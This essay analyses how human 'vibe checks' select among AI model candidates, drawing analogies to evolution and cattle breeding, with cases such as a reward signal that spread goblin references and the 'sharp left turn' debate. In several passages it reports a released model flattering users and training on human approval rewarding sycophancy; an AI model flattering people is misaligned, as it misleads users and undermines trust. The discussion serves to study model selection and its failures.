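A vague impression is easier to act on when someone can count what it refers to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The habit did not show up as a drop in test scores, and a person had to suggest looking for it.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This confirmed the researcher's hunch, which came too late to affect the choice of GPT-5.1 for release.

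OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. The post gives the percentage rise but not how often the words appeared, and a word can become almost three times as common and still be rare. A goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming. But OpenAI could not tell from one comparison between two models whether the habit would keep growing.

In March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations the mentions came from. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

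The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. Reusing the model's outputs as worked examples could then reinforce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's worked examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

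OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When employees tried it in Codex, they immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, and the company added an instruction to avoid them.

Staff who tested GPT-5.5 caught the fault before launch, and OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions, but the habit remained in its weights. This seems a sensible compromise for a fault as minor as the goblins. In April 2025, OpenAI also tried changing the instructions first, but then withdrew HH because its flattery was a more serious problem.

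The earlier decision to tolerate the goblins in GPT-5.1 is harder to judge. The researcher had noticed a real pattern and the count had confirmed it, but neither the observation nor the count showed that a reward signal was causing the pattern or that it would pass into later training data. An investigation in November might have found the cause before GPT-5.5 started training. But investigating every odd word this thoroughly would leave a company little time for other work.

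### A choice between near-equal checkpoints

Researchers can also use hands-on judgement to choose between candidates when none has an obvious fault. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) describes a small model that shortens the text a coding agent sends to a larger model, such as files and error messages. It processes this text one segment at a time, deleting or shortening each one. The developers trained it to imitate a larger teacher model, GPT-4.1 mini.

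The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and compared the last five on 100 segments from software projects that were not in the training data.

| Checkpoint | Agreed with teacher on keeping or deleting | Share of teacher's deletions it also made | Output length as share of input | Similarity to teacher's text (chrF score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,800 | 47% | 29% | 23.3% | 30.1 |
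| Step 2,000 (released) | 49% | 24% | 23.6% | 34.2 |
| Step 2,200 | 50% | 32% | 22.1% | 33.2 |
| Step 2,400 | 49% | 24% | 23.1% | 34.4 |
| Step 2,538 (final) | 50% | 20% | 25.0% | 34.8 |

Shi and Chen consider step 2,200 marginally the best on these metrics, but they released step 2,000, the only checkpoint to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. They add that step 2,000 showed no structural anomaly, whereas on one diagnostic workload the final checkpoint shortened the most important class of segments more than the next class, the reverse of what it was supposed to do.

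The anomaly is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives a reason to reject the final checkpoint but not step 2,200. The paper's audit also found the same reversal in the training data, where the teacher typically cut the most important segments to 37.9% of their original length and the next class to 40.8%. The final checkpoint may simply have learned this reversal from its training examples.

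The choice of step 2,000 over step 2,200 is therefore based on the four workload tests. The paper doesn't explain what these involved, who judged the results or how step 2,200 failed. If each test had a fixed standard for passing, the tests were closer to a small benchmark than a vibe check.

Even so, the metrics gave little reason to choose step 2,200 over the released checkpoint. It beat the released checkpoint by only one segment out of 100 on keep-or-delete decisions. With a sample that small, the released checkpoint's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 59%. Never deleting anything would have matched the teacher 59% of the time, more often than any of the five checkpoints did. That result shows a weakness in the whole recipe but doesn't help much in choosing a checkpoint.

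Readers also can't tell from the paper whether the developers chose well. In their largest test, the developers gave a stronger model shortened code and asked it to fix 300 software problems, but they ran this test only with the released checkpoint. To their credit, they warn that anyone repeating the comparison from the published numbers would pick step 2,200, and they say that "the tiebreak was behavioral".

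Hands-on testing changed the outcome for SmolLM3 and Paritok-4B, where acting on the findings sacrificed almost nothing on the metrics. With HH, OpenAI chose to keep a clear gain in users' preferences rather than follow its testers' advice.

### The cases that stay private

These cases are a biased sample of hands-on testing. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about HH after a public backlash. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the goblin post had a similar origin. People had found the instruction about creatures in Codex the week before, and enough of them were talking about it that OpenAI apparently felt it had to explain. Hugging Face set out in its guide to describe the failures that other reports leave out, arguing that published research tends to "only show what worked". Even so, the guide includes only vibe checks that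 found something.

False alarms are especially hard to detect. If testers object to a good model and the company drops it, nobody finds out that users would have liked it. If the company overrules them and the launch goes well, everyone has reason to forget the objection. Companies also have little reason to publicise doubts about a model they are selling. Between February and April 2025, OpenAI's release notes reported only favourable hands-on impressions of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3.

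Silent misses, where testers try a faulty model and notice nothing, usually become public only if the fault causes trouble later. GG's flattery became widely known because HH's was so much worse. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, explaining in one sentence of its release notes that automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. If anyone tested that version by hand, the testing did not prevent its release.

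The missing cases matter because successes alone don't show how often a team's objections are right. Suppose two teams each test 100 candidates, five of which have a serious hidden fault. Both teams object to four of the five, but the first also objects to five of the 95 sound candidates, and the second to 60 of them. Both can report the same four successes, yet the first team's objections are right 44% of the time (four out of nine) and the second's only about 6% (four out of 64). A company might reasonably delay a launch when the first team objects, but doing so for the second would hold back 60 sound models to stop four bad ones.

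OpenAI's published accounts don't show whether its Model Behavior team objected to updates often or rarely. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, but it has described its testers' doubts about only the last. Ignoring those doubts in April would be a more defensible mistake if the testers had also said that the first four updates felt off and those launches had gone well, and a worse one if they had rarely objected before.

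## Whether a human judge gives selection foresight

A company that drops its most popular candidate because testers expect trouble later is using foresight, which natural selection lacks because it depends only on reproduction that has already happened. Mutations arise whether or not an animal will need them, and a mutation that leaves animals with more surviving offspring tends to spread, even if it harms the species later. If thin fur saves mice energy during a few centuries of mild winters, thin-furred mice will gradually replace the rest, and nothing preserves thick-furred mice for the next ice age.

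Foresight means choosing a variant for its expected later consequences and not only for its present performance. Releasing whichever candidate scores highest on today's tests involves no more foresight than natural selection does. A developer is at least trying to use foresight if they reject that candidate because they expect its eagerness to please to harm some users over months of conversation. Whether this improves the result depends on how accurate the expectation is.

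### Where evolution fits in AI development

Writers on AI risk have argued for years over which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Their main concern was whether AI might take a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability after which its safety training no longer works. The usual precedent is humans, whose ancestors evolution selected for leaving descendants, but who later invented contraception and landed on the moon.

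The common version of the analogy compares evolution, which adjusted genes and arrived at a brain, to a training run, which adjusts weights and arrives at a model. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, finds three assumptions in this version: an automated search produces the thinking system, the search does most of the design work, and the finished system can think without any more searching. Byrnes expects at most two of them to hold for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth). Byrnes points out that people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves and used automated search mainly to adjust a few settings.

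Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that trains a model. Training then corresponds to an animal's learning during its life, and the trained model to the adult animal. The engineers who write the code take evolution's place, which Byrnes calls "intelligent design, not evolution". In this analogy, a training recipe is part of the genome, and developers who choose among recipes do what evolution did for animals.

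*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the common version for a different reason. By Pope's estimate, a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only slight genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, and progress became enormously faster. Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their compute into one large run instead of training millions of small learners and deleting each one. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) summarizes this view by describing training as more like a single continuous lifetime.

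This describes the big pre-training runs of 2023 better than it describes work on post-training recipes. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training process as it used for the final run. In post-training, teams often use far more compute on experiments than on the last few runs. They never build on most of their experimental models, and mainly keep what they learned about the recipe. This is fairly close to Pope's description of evolution, although the experiments start from an already trained base model. Developers can also put one model's outputs into the next model's training data, which is more like cultural transmission.

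Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution as evidence. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn practically nothing. Mowshowitz answers that if such a company had come to dominate the car market, this would be well worth knowing. Mowshowitz adds that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and people consciously tried to maximise their offspring, everyone would find this reassuring about AI, so the opposite history should also count as some evidence.

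People also disagree about whether the analogy predicts anything or only fits known facts. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant lists parallels between evolution and deep learning, and another replies that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy unnecessary. The most useful parallel for recipes is the first on the list, that selection increases whatever it selects for, as long as there is variation and heredity. Recipes vary, and later models inherit them. So whether or not the process is called evolution, whatever developers select for should become more common, whether they use benchmarks or their own impressions.

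### The argument for foresight

Four years later, Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, separated two ways of judging an idea. One is to collect new evidence from the world. The other is discernment, a sense of whether the idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. Mathematicians, for instance, used discernment to build up their subject over centuries without software to check their proofs. Evolution has no discernment, so it succeeds only at tasks that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error.

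A vibe check depends heavily on discernment. The tester has some evidence, namely the answers the candidate gives, but has to judge what they imply about months of use by people who will ask different questions. The argument that such a judge gives selection foresight has three premises:

1. Researchers propose changes to a recipe for reasons, so their variants are better than random ones.
2. They can reject a high-scoring candidate because they expect it to do harm later.
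3. They can change the standard itself when they see that it rewards the wrong thing.

If all of these hold, developers can avoid results that selection on scores alone would produce. Byrnes considers the objection that the fields that have to rely on discernment, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have arguably made the least progress. He thinks this has "a kernel of truth" but is much too strong, since most intellectual progress mixes discernment with evidence, and people need discernment even to work out which evidence to collect.

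The reply is good for research in general, but it is harder to apply to vibe checks, because a tester may never find out whether an objection was right.

### Proposing changes for reasons

Researchers have reasons for most of what they try. A post-training team also has more control over variation than Darwin's breeders had, because it makes its own variants. In a passage collected in *Darwinism, Stated by Darwin himself*, Darwin wrote that man "does not cause variability" and can only select and accumulate the variations that appear.

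The contrast with biology is less sharp than it looks. Kaznatcheev and Kording, in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022), treat each year's published algorithms as a population that changes through variation, inheritance and survival. They write that new ideas in deep learning don't seem random, whereas mutations are. But a random change in a gene need not produce a random change in the body. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so a mutation that makes a leg longer can work without a second mutation to extend the blood supply. Past selection has shaped how bodies develop, so some new mutations turn out better than chance would suggest, even though the process involves no expectation about the future.

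In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tries to measure how much human direction adds, using 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In 568 of them, researchers removed a whole component from a model. Performance fell in 68% of these cases, hardly changed in 19% and rose in 13%. By comparison, 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms Spiro considers, which range from viruses to humans. Spiro attributes the difference to the advantage of directed search over blind search.

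The 13% is weak evidence for this, mainly because removing a component improves a model only when its designers had included something it was better off without. Researchers also tend to remove components to show that they matter, rather than to improve the model. So the figure may reflect how often published designs contain a mistake more than how often researchers' ideas work.

The figure also depends on how the data were collected. Spiro picked 140 of the experiments by hand from landmark papers, and none of them showed a benefit. A language model extracted the other 795, and 15.3% of those showed a benefit. Spiro attributes the difference to substitutions that improved performance, which the extracted set includes and the hand-picked set does not. But the 13% covers only removals. If the 140 hand-picked cases are among the 568, then all of the roughly 74 beneficial removals come from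 the remaining 428, a rate of about 17%, so the rate seems to depend on whether a person or a program selected the experiments even when only removals are counted.

Landmark papers may contain better designs. The extraction may also have gone wrong in some cases. For a measure such as error rate, lower is better, and a program that didn't account for this would record a harmful removal as beneficial.

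Spiro had individual measurements for only two of the organisms and generated artificial samples for the others from published summary statistics. The 1 to 6% range is little affected because it comes from the summaries themselves. But the use of artificial samples weakens Spiro's broader claim that effects in AI and biology follow the same kind of distribution and differ mainly in the share that is beneficial.

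All the effects Spiro counts are immediate changes in a measured score, so even flawless data of this kind would show only that researchers are good at improving present performance. In a better test of the premise, researchers would write down what they expect from each recipe change before running it, and their changes would be compared with ones picked at random.

### How well anyone predicts results

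Wen and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. In their task, the predictor reads descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and says which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Many promising ideas fail when implemented, so good predictions would save a lot of work. Leading general-purpose models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. Wen and colleagues had expected language models to predict better than human experts, since a model can take in far more papers and results than a person can.

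Training on known outcomes seems to help a great deal. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers built a large set of idea comparisons with results from public leaderboards and trained small models on it. These models matched or beat frontier models without this training. The work covers only language processing, the leaderboard records may contain errors, and the researchers have not yet shown that the predictions help anyone choose what to work on.

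Wide reading alone did not give the general-purpose models a useful sense of what would work. Human researchers have also run experiments, so they may do better. But they probably still need feedback, and a tester who judges a few candidates a year gets little.

The task in both studies is easier than the tester's in one important way. A team can compare two ideas on a benchmark in days or weeks, while a harm that builds up through long use may take months to appear and may have several causes. Evidence that people are good at predicting benchmark results would be encouraging, but it would not show that they can predict this kind of harm.

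### Methodical and unconscious selection

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin described two ways people change domestic animals. In methodical selection, a breeder works "with a distinct object in view", such as a superior new strain. Unconscious selection happens because everyone tries to own and breed from the best animals. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs without intending to change the breed, but it changes over the generations. Darwin considered unconscious selection more important for his argument.

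The same tester can select both methodically and unconsciously. Rejecting a candidate for flattery because the Model Spec discourages it is methodical selection. If the tester also tends to prefer candidates that give long, confident answers, without ever having decided that such answers are better, that selection is unconscious. Later models can inherit traits selected in either way.

Darwin was astonished when famous breeders showed him animals that looked alike to him and explained why they had paired particular ones. People who work with language models every day probably also notice differences that most users would miss. But even a skilled judge can see a small difference clearly without knowing what other changes come with it.

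### The dwarf gene in show cattle

Beef cattle in the United States are a well-documented example. *North American Beef Breeding and the Modernization of the International Cattle Breeding* (Derry, 2022) traces how breeders came to favour short, compact animals, believing that cattle which matured early at a small size gave tender beef economically. From the 1920s the fashion became more extreme. Show judges consistently rewarded the compact type, agricultural colleges offered theories to support it, and breeders of Herefords, Angus and Shorthorns selected for the type that won prizes. Some ranchers thought that very short-legged Herefords fattened more easily, though this was hard to prove. One historian Derry quotes says that spectators found compact cattle "more loveable".

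By the 1950s, it was clear that many of these herds carried a gene for dwarfism. The gene is recessive, so an animal with one copy, called a carrier, does not have the disorder. Time's *Sinister Gene* reports that when two carriers mate, on average a quarter of their calves are dwarfs and half are carriers, and that when a carrier mates with an animal free of the gene, none of the calves are dwarfs but half are carriers. Dwarf calves often died young, and the survivors grew to about half of normal size.

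With this pattern of inheritance, the defect looks negligible for most of the time it is spreading. If a share *c* of the breeding animals are carriers and they mate at random, *c*² of matings are between two carriers, and *c*²/4 of all calves are dwarfs. A tenfold rise in carriers, from 5% to 50%, therefore makes dwarfs a hundred times as common, from one calf in 1,600 to one in 16.

The judges' taste seems to have helped the dwarfism gene spread. As a group, carriers had shorter legs and matured earlier than other cattle, and the judges were looking for those traits. Gregory, Roubicek and colleagues (1953), in *Inheritance of bovine dwarfism and the detection of heterozygotes*, concluded that breeders "definitely, though unconsciously" favoured carriers when choosing sires. A 1956 survey that Derry cites estimated that the United States had about 50,000 dwarf-producing Herefords. The breeding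 fashion can't explain everything, since popular bulls have so many calves that any gene they carry will spread. Still, a paper from Oklahoma State University Extension describes intense selection for small cattle as the generally accepted cause.

Judges claimed they could recognise a carrier by looking at it. According to Derry, research suggested that they were right only half the time, no better than chance. Yet carriers did look different. Gregory and colleagues could tell them from other animals with high accuracy by measuring the profile of the head. So the judges responded to the gene's effects strongly enough to favour carriers, but could not identify carriers when they tried.

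The judges had a long-term aim. They chose compact animals partly because they expected them to be more profitable to raise, so by Darwin's definition they were selecting methodically for body type, but they were also selecting unconsciously for the gene. A vibe check can go wrong in the same way if a quality that testers like tends to come with a fault they cannot see. In a harmless example at OpenAI, a reward meant to encourage playful language also spread references to goblins.

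Unlike cattle breeders, AI developers can test a candidate on thousands of conversations in a day and go back to an old checkpoint if a new one disappoints. These advantages help most with faults that show up in single conversations. To detect something like emotional reliance on a chatbot, developers may have to wait about as long as a breeder waits for a calf.

### Herds that measurement chose

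In 1934, federal researchers at Miles City, Montana, began breeding a line of Hereford cattle by a different standard, selecting for rapid growth among other traits (*Beefing Up Herefords With Line 1*, AgResearch Magazine, 1996). The beef industry disliked the lanky, angular animals of Line 1, but they lacked the dwarf gene that some of the most popular bulls elsewhere carried. Breeders later used Line 1 to help remove the gene from their own herds, and by 1996 at least two thirds of registered American Herefords used for breeding had Line 1 ancestors.

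Judges selected cattle by eye and the researchers selected theirs by measurement, but luck may explain much of why the researchers' herd stayed free of dwarfs. The herd descends from two half-brother bulls and 50 cows, with no new animals since. A herd that small could easily have started without the dwarfism gene, in which case any method of selection would have kept it free of dwarfs. Decades of inbreeding also lowered the herd's fertility and the survival of its calves.

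The best example of foresight in this history is how Hereford breeders got rid of the gene. Working with scientists and their breed association, they traced pedigrees and ran breeding trials, then destroyed entire lines that they thought might include carriers. By 1970, the defect had virtually disappeared from the breed. The breeders rejected healthy, often prizewinning animals because of what their descendants might be like, which natural selection cannot do.

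Their foresight came from a theory of inheritance, good records and test matings, and very little of it came from judging cattle by eye. The AI counterpart would be a tester whose unease about a candidate leads to a specific hypothesis the team can check.

### How accurate an objection has to be

Checking takes time, and sometimes a company has to decide on the objection alone. Suppose that releasing a sound candidate brings a gain *G*, releasing a faulty one causes a loss *L*, and dropping a candidate brings neither. If a share *p* of the testers' objections are right, dropping a candidate when they object pays off if

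*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Of the two imaginary teams of testers in the discussion of false alarms, the careful one was right in four of its nine objections. The company should therefore follow its advice whenever the loss from a fault would be more than 1.25 times the gain from a sound release. The team that objected to nearly everything was right in only four of 64, so its objections are worth following only if the loss would be more than 15 times the gain.

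The value of foresight therefore depends on the potential harm as well as on the judge. If the fault might contribute to a user's death, the company should consider even the second team's objection. If the fault is a tendency to mention goblins, the company could reasonably overrule the first team. A short delay for further tests is a much smaller loss than dropping the candidate, so weaker evidence can justify it. But this calculation assumes that the company knows *p*, which it won't if it keeps no record of its testers' objections.

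### Changing the standard

Developers often decide that a test no longer measures what they want. Natural selection has no standard that anyone could revise in this way, and when the climate changes, different animals survive without anyone having decided that they should.

But most of the changes described so far came after the damage. OpenAI had already withdrawn HH when it promised to let personality problems block a launch. Cattle judges began to favor taller, leaner animals after 1960, when dwarfism was already a scandal and buyers wanted bigger cattle. Responding to a failure is valuable, and people can do it much faster than evolution, but it is learning from experience rather than foresight.

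Judges can also keep applying the new standard long after the problem it was meant to solve has mostly gone. Derry reports that they kept favouring ever larger cattle until the late 1980s, long after dwarfism had almost vanished from Herefords. On a scale of skeletal size that normally runs from 1 to 11, show cattle of the 1950s often scored below 1, and by 1990 the winners averaged 10 or more.

Anthropic's 2022 test for sycophancy is a better example of foresight. About three years before HH, someone had realized that training on human approval could reward flattery and had created an automated way to measure it. This foresight existed in the industry but did not affect OpenAI's decision to launch.

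A standard chosen for good reasons can still stop working. Byrnes imagines evolution as an intelligent designer called Ev, who stands for AI programmers. Ev gives early humans taste receptors and a drive to seek out certain foods. The design suits the world Ev knows, but Ev does not expect people to invent ice cream and cola. Replacing blind selection with a thoughtful designer removes one source of error, but the designer still has to predict conditions that the new creatures will help create.

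### When the market overrules the judge

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes a common hope that AI systems need not turn out selfish and competitive, as creatures shaped by natural selection tend to, because people make them. This hope depends on people being free to act on what they foresee, but a company that consistently rejects models its users prefer may lose those users to a competitor, along with the revenue that would have funded its next model. If that happens often enough, the recipes that survive will be the ones that please users now, regardless of what testers expected of them.

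The cattle breeders faced similar pressure. The American Angus Association says that the preference for small, compact cattle peaked in the mid- to late 1950s, several years after scientists had explained how dwarfism is inherited. It also says that the appeal of such cattle weakened support for eliminating the defect. In 1956, a group calling itself "A Committee of Angus Breeders" asked the association to stop researching dwarfism and collecting carriers' pedigrees. The association continued, but some breeders altered pedigrees to hide connections with suspect herds.

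Once buyers had seen dwarf calves, they turned against the gene rather indiscriminately. All bulls from Sunbeam Farms, an Oklahoma herd whose Angus had been in great demand, got a reputation for siring dwarfs, whether they did or not. OpenAI's users reacted just as quickly to HH. Customers can punish a fault severely if they notice it and know where it came from. A judge's foresight is most useful for faults that customers notice late or never trace back to the product, and those are the faults where the company has the least commercial reason to listen to the judge.

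Line 1 survived its unpopular years because a government research station owned it and did not need to sell bulls to judges or ranchers. A developer could imitate this on a small scale by continuing to develop a candidate that its testers preferred and its users did not, then comparing it a year later with the line its users preferred. Storing the checkpoint would cost almost nothing, but the company would pay for a second series of training runs without getting a product from them.

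## How strongly a vibe check can shape a model: a worked calculation

Show judges changed breeds of cattle by picking a few winners each year. Testers can change a line of AI models in the same way, and the size of the change depends on how many candidates they choose from, how closely their impressions follow each trait, and how much the candidates differ. Animal and plant breeders combine these three quantities in a formula. No developer has published the figures needed to apply it to a real vibe check, so the calculations below use assumed numbers for illustration.

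### The breeder's equation

Breeders in Illinois began selecting corn for high oil content in 1896. *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the figures for one early round. The average oil content was 4.78%. The breeders chose 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and those plants' offspring averaged 5.1%. The chosen plants were 0.42 percentage points above the original average and their offspring were 0.32 points above it, so about 76% of the advantage passed to the next generation. The rest presumably came from things a plant cannot pass on, such as good soil.

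The breeder's equation states this as R = h² × S. S is the advantage of the chosen parents over the average, R is the improvement in the next generation, and h², the heritability, is the share that carries over (here 0.76). *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter on the genetics of selection, also gives a more general version, which in the terms of a vibe check becomes:

expected gain in a trait = selection intensity × correlation of the impression with the trait × the trait's spread

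The spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates. The correlation is 1 if impressions follow the trait perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Selection intensity measures how selective the process is. If a trait follows a bell curve, the best of five candidates averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the intensity is 1.16. With ten candidates, it rises only to 1.54.

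If the company releases the favourite, it copies the weights exactly and keeps the whole gain. If it keeps only the recipe and trains a new model, it loses whatever came from luck in that particular run. Plant breeders face a similar choice. In the lecture notes *Short-Term Selection Response*, Walsh (2023) explains that picking the best clone gives a larger immediate gain than breeding from seed but leaves much less variation for later rounds. A company that has picked one checkpoint likewise has to create new variants before it can select again.

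Selection can also change a trait that nobody was judging when the same inherited causes affect both that trait and the one being judged. Breeders call this a correlated response. In *Selection on Multiple Traits*, Walsh (2023) shows that two traits that occur together in the selected parents may not change together in the offspring if only the environment linked them. For a model, a single reward signal that raises both playfulness and talk of goblins will do so again in the next training run. But if one run produced a model that was both playful and good at chess by chance, retraining probably wouldn't produce that combination again.

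### Picking a favourite out of five

Suppose a developer has five candidates. Each has some true quality, meaning how good the company would judge it to be after months of real use, and some level of fluency. Both traits have a spread of 1 and are unrelated to each other. A tester's impression depends on both, plus noise from mood, luck and the choice of prompts:

impression = 0.5 × quality + 0.4 × fluency + noise

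The noise is just large enough that impressions also have a spread of 1, so their correlation is 0.5 with quality and 0.4 with fluency. This tester is fairly good and cares more about quality than about style.

Picking the favourite then gains 1.16 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.58 standard deviations of quality and 1.16 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.47 of fluency. On a bell curve, a candidate 0.58 standard deviations above average is better than about 72% of the candidates the same process might have produced. That is a useful gain for a few days of trying out models, though the company may not have wanted the extra fluency.

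The gain in quality shrinks if automated tests have already removed the weaker candidates and the finalists are nearly equal in quality. Suppose the spread of quality falls to 0.3, while the tester's weights, the noise and the spread of fluency stay the same. The spread of impressions falls slightly, to 0.88, and their correlation with quality drops to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.88 = 0.17. The gain in quality is then 1.16 × 0.17 × 0.3, or about 0.06. The gain in fluency rises to 0.53, because fluency now explains more of the differences between impressions.

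| Spread of quality among finalists | Gain in quality | Gain in fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.35 |

The gain in quality falls so steeply because a smaller spread leaves less quality to gain and makes differences in quality harder for the tester to see. With these weights, the gain in quality divided by the gain in fluency is 1.25 times the square of the spread.

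So a vibe check selects mostly for style when the finalists are similar in quality. But finalists that tie on coding and maths benchmarks can still differ greatly in how they handle a long conversation or a vague request. When quality varies this much, as with the early SmolLM3 model that ignored its system message, the tester's impression is very useful. The weight a developer gives a vibe check should therefore depend on what the benchmarks leave out.

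Averaging the impressions of several testers reduces noise, which is why breeders often average several measurements of an animal. But it also strengthens selection for any taste the testers share, including a preference for fluency that the company would rather ignore. If ten testers have the same weights but independent noise, averaging their impressions raises the gain in quality from 0.58 to 0.85 when the candidates differ widely. When the finalists are nearly equal, the gain in quality rises only from 0.06 to 0.11, while the gain in fluency rises from 0.53 to 0.95.

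Through correlated response, selection can also change traits the testers never notice. Suppose fluency and flattery have a correlation of 0.6 across candidates because the same reward signal encourages both. When choosing between near-equal finalists, testers who cannot see the flattery would still raise it by 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.32 standard deviations, which is five times the gain in quality.

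### Why the favourite usually disappoints

The favourite in the first example made an impression 1.16 standard deviations above average, but its quality was only 0.58 above average. A manager who expected its quality to match the impression would be disappointed, even if the testers had no bias towards fluency. The candidate with the highest of several noisy scores has usually been lucky as well as good, and that luck won't carry over to later use.

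Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the errors. With 30 options, the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

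The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more often chosen on merit. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. Their original paper had put the average disappointment at 0.22, which overstated how quickly it shrinks.

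Picking the favourite can still be a sound decision even when the estimate of its value is too optimistic, as the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out. To correct the estimate, the developer should shrink it towards what they expected beforehand. This means halving the favourite's lead in the first example and cutting it by about 94% when the finalists are nearly equal.

Shrinking the estimates usually leaves the same candidate ranked first, but it can change the ranking when some candidates have had more testing than others. Suppose one tester gives candidate A an impression of 1.5, while 20 testers give candidate B an average of 0.8. In the model with a quality spread of 1, the expected quality is 0.75 for A and 0.76 for B, so the developer should choose B despite its lower score.

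Benchmarks have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and re-ranked the models on each sample. They estimate that luck inflated the 79.2% score of the two tied leaders by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. A tester probably wouldn't notice inflation of that size, but it can put the wrong candidate first.

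Human votes can also reward the luckiest of many entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies privately testing several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later called LMArena, and publishing only the best. In a simulation, a family of models with a lower average score could overtake a better family that entered only one model. Some of the winner's lead is real because the variants differ, but readers of the leaderboard can't tell how much.

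Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the breeder's formula on language models. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, usually four versions at a time, and picked the version that scored best on a small set of questions. They then tested the winner on questions not used to choose it. When they chose using 16 questions, the winner kept only 1% to 51% of its lead over the other versions. Across nine settings and several sizes of question set, the formula predicted this share with an average error of about six percentage points. The experiment used automatic scoring to select instructions, rather than human testers to select recipes, but it shows that the formula can work outside breeding.

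Hu and Tang also describe a worse outcome than disappointment, in which true performance gradually declines while every update looks like an improvement. This happens when the new versions in each round are all equally good but slightly worse than the current one, and the team switches whenever one scores higher on fresh questions. A team that runs a vibe check on each update and keeps whichever version feels better could make its model worse in the same way, particularly if it never compares the latest model with one from a year earlier.

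### The 2.3 bits in a choice

Another way to judge a vibe check's strength is to measure how much information it provides. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of five candidates provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and ranking all five provides at most about 6.9 bits.

Training uses far more information than a vibe check does. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a program that marks each answer right or wrong supplies up to one bit per answer, so a run with 100,000 answers could supply up to 100,000 bits. The real figure is lower because many marks are predictable, but still thousands of times what the testers contribute. A vibe check on finished candidates can therefore only favour abilities and habits that training has already produced, and can't teach a model to write code or be tactful.

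The choice can still matter, even when it conveys little information. A publisher who tosses a coin to decide between two novels uses one bit, but the result determines which book people read. Testers can also say more than which candidate they prefer. If they report that a model flatters people and the team changes a reward signal in response, the next training run applies that opinion to thousands of answers.

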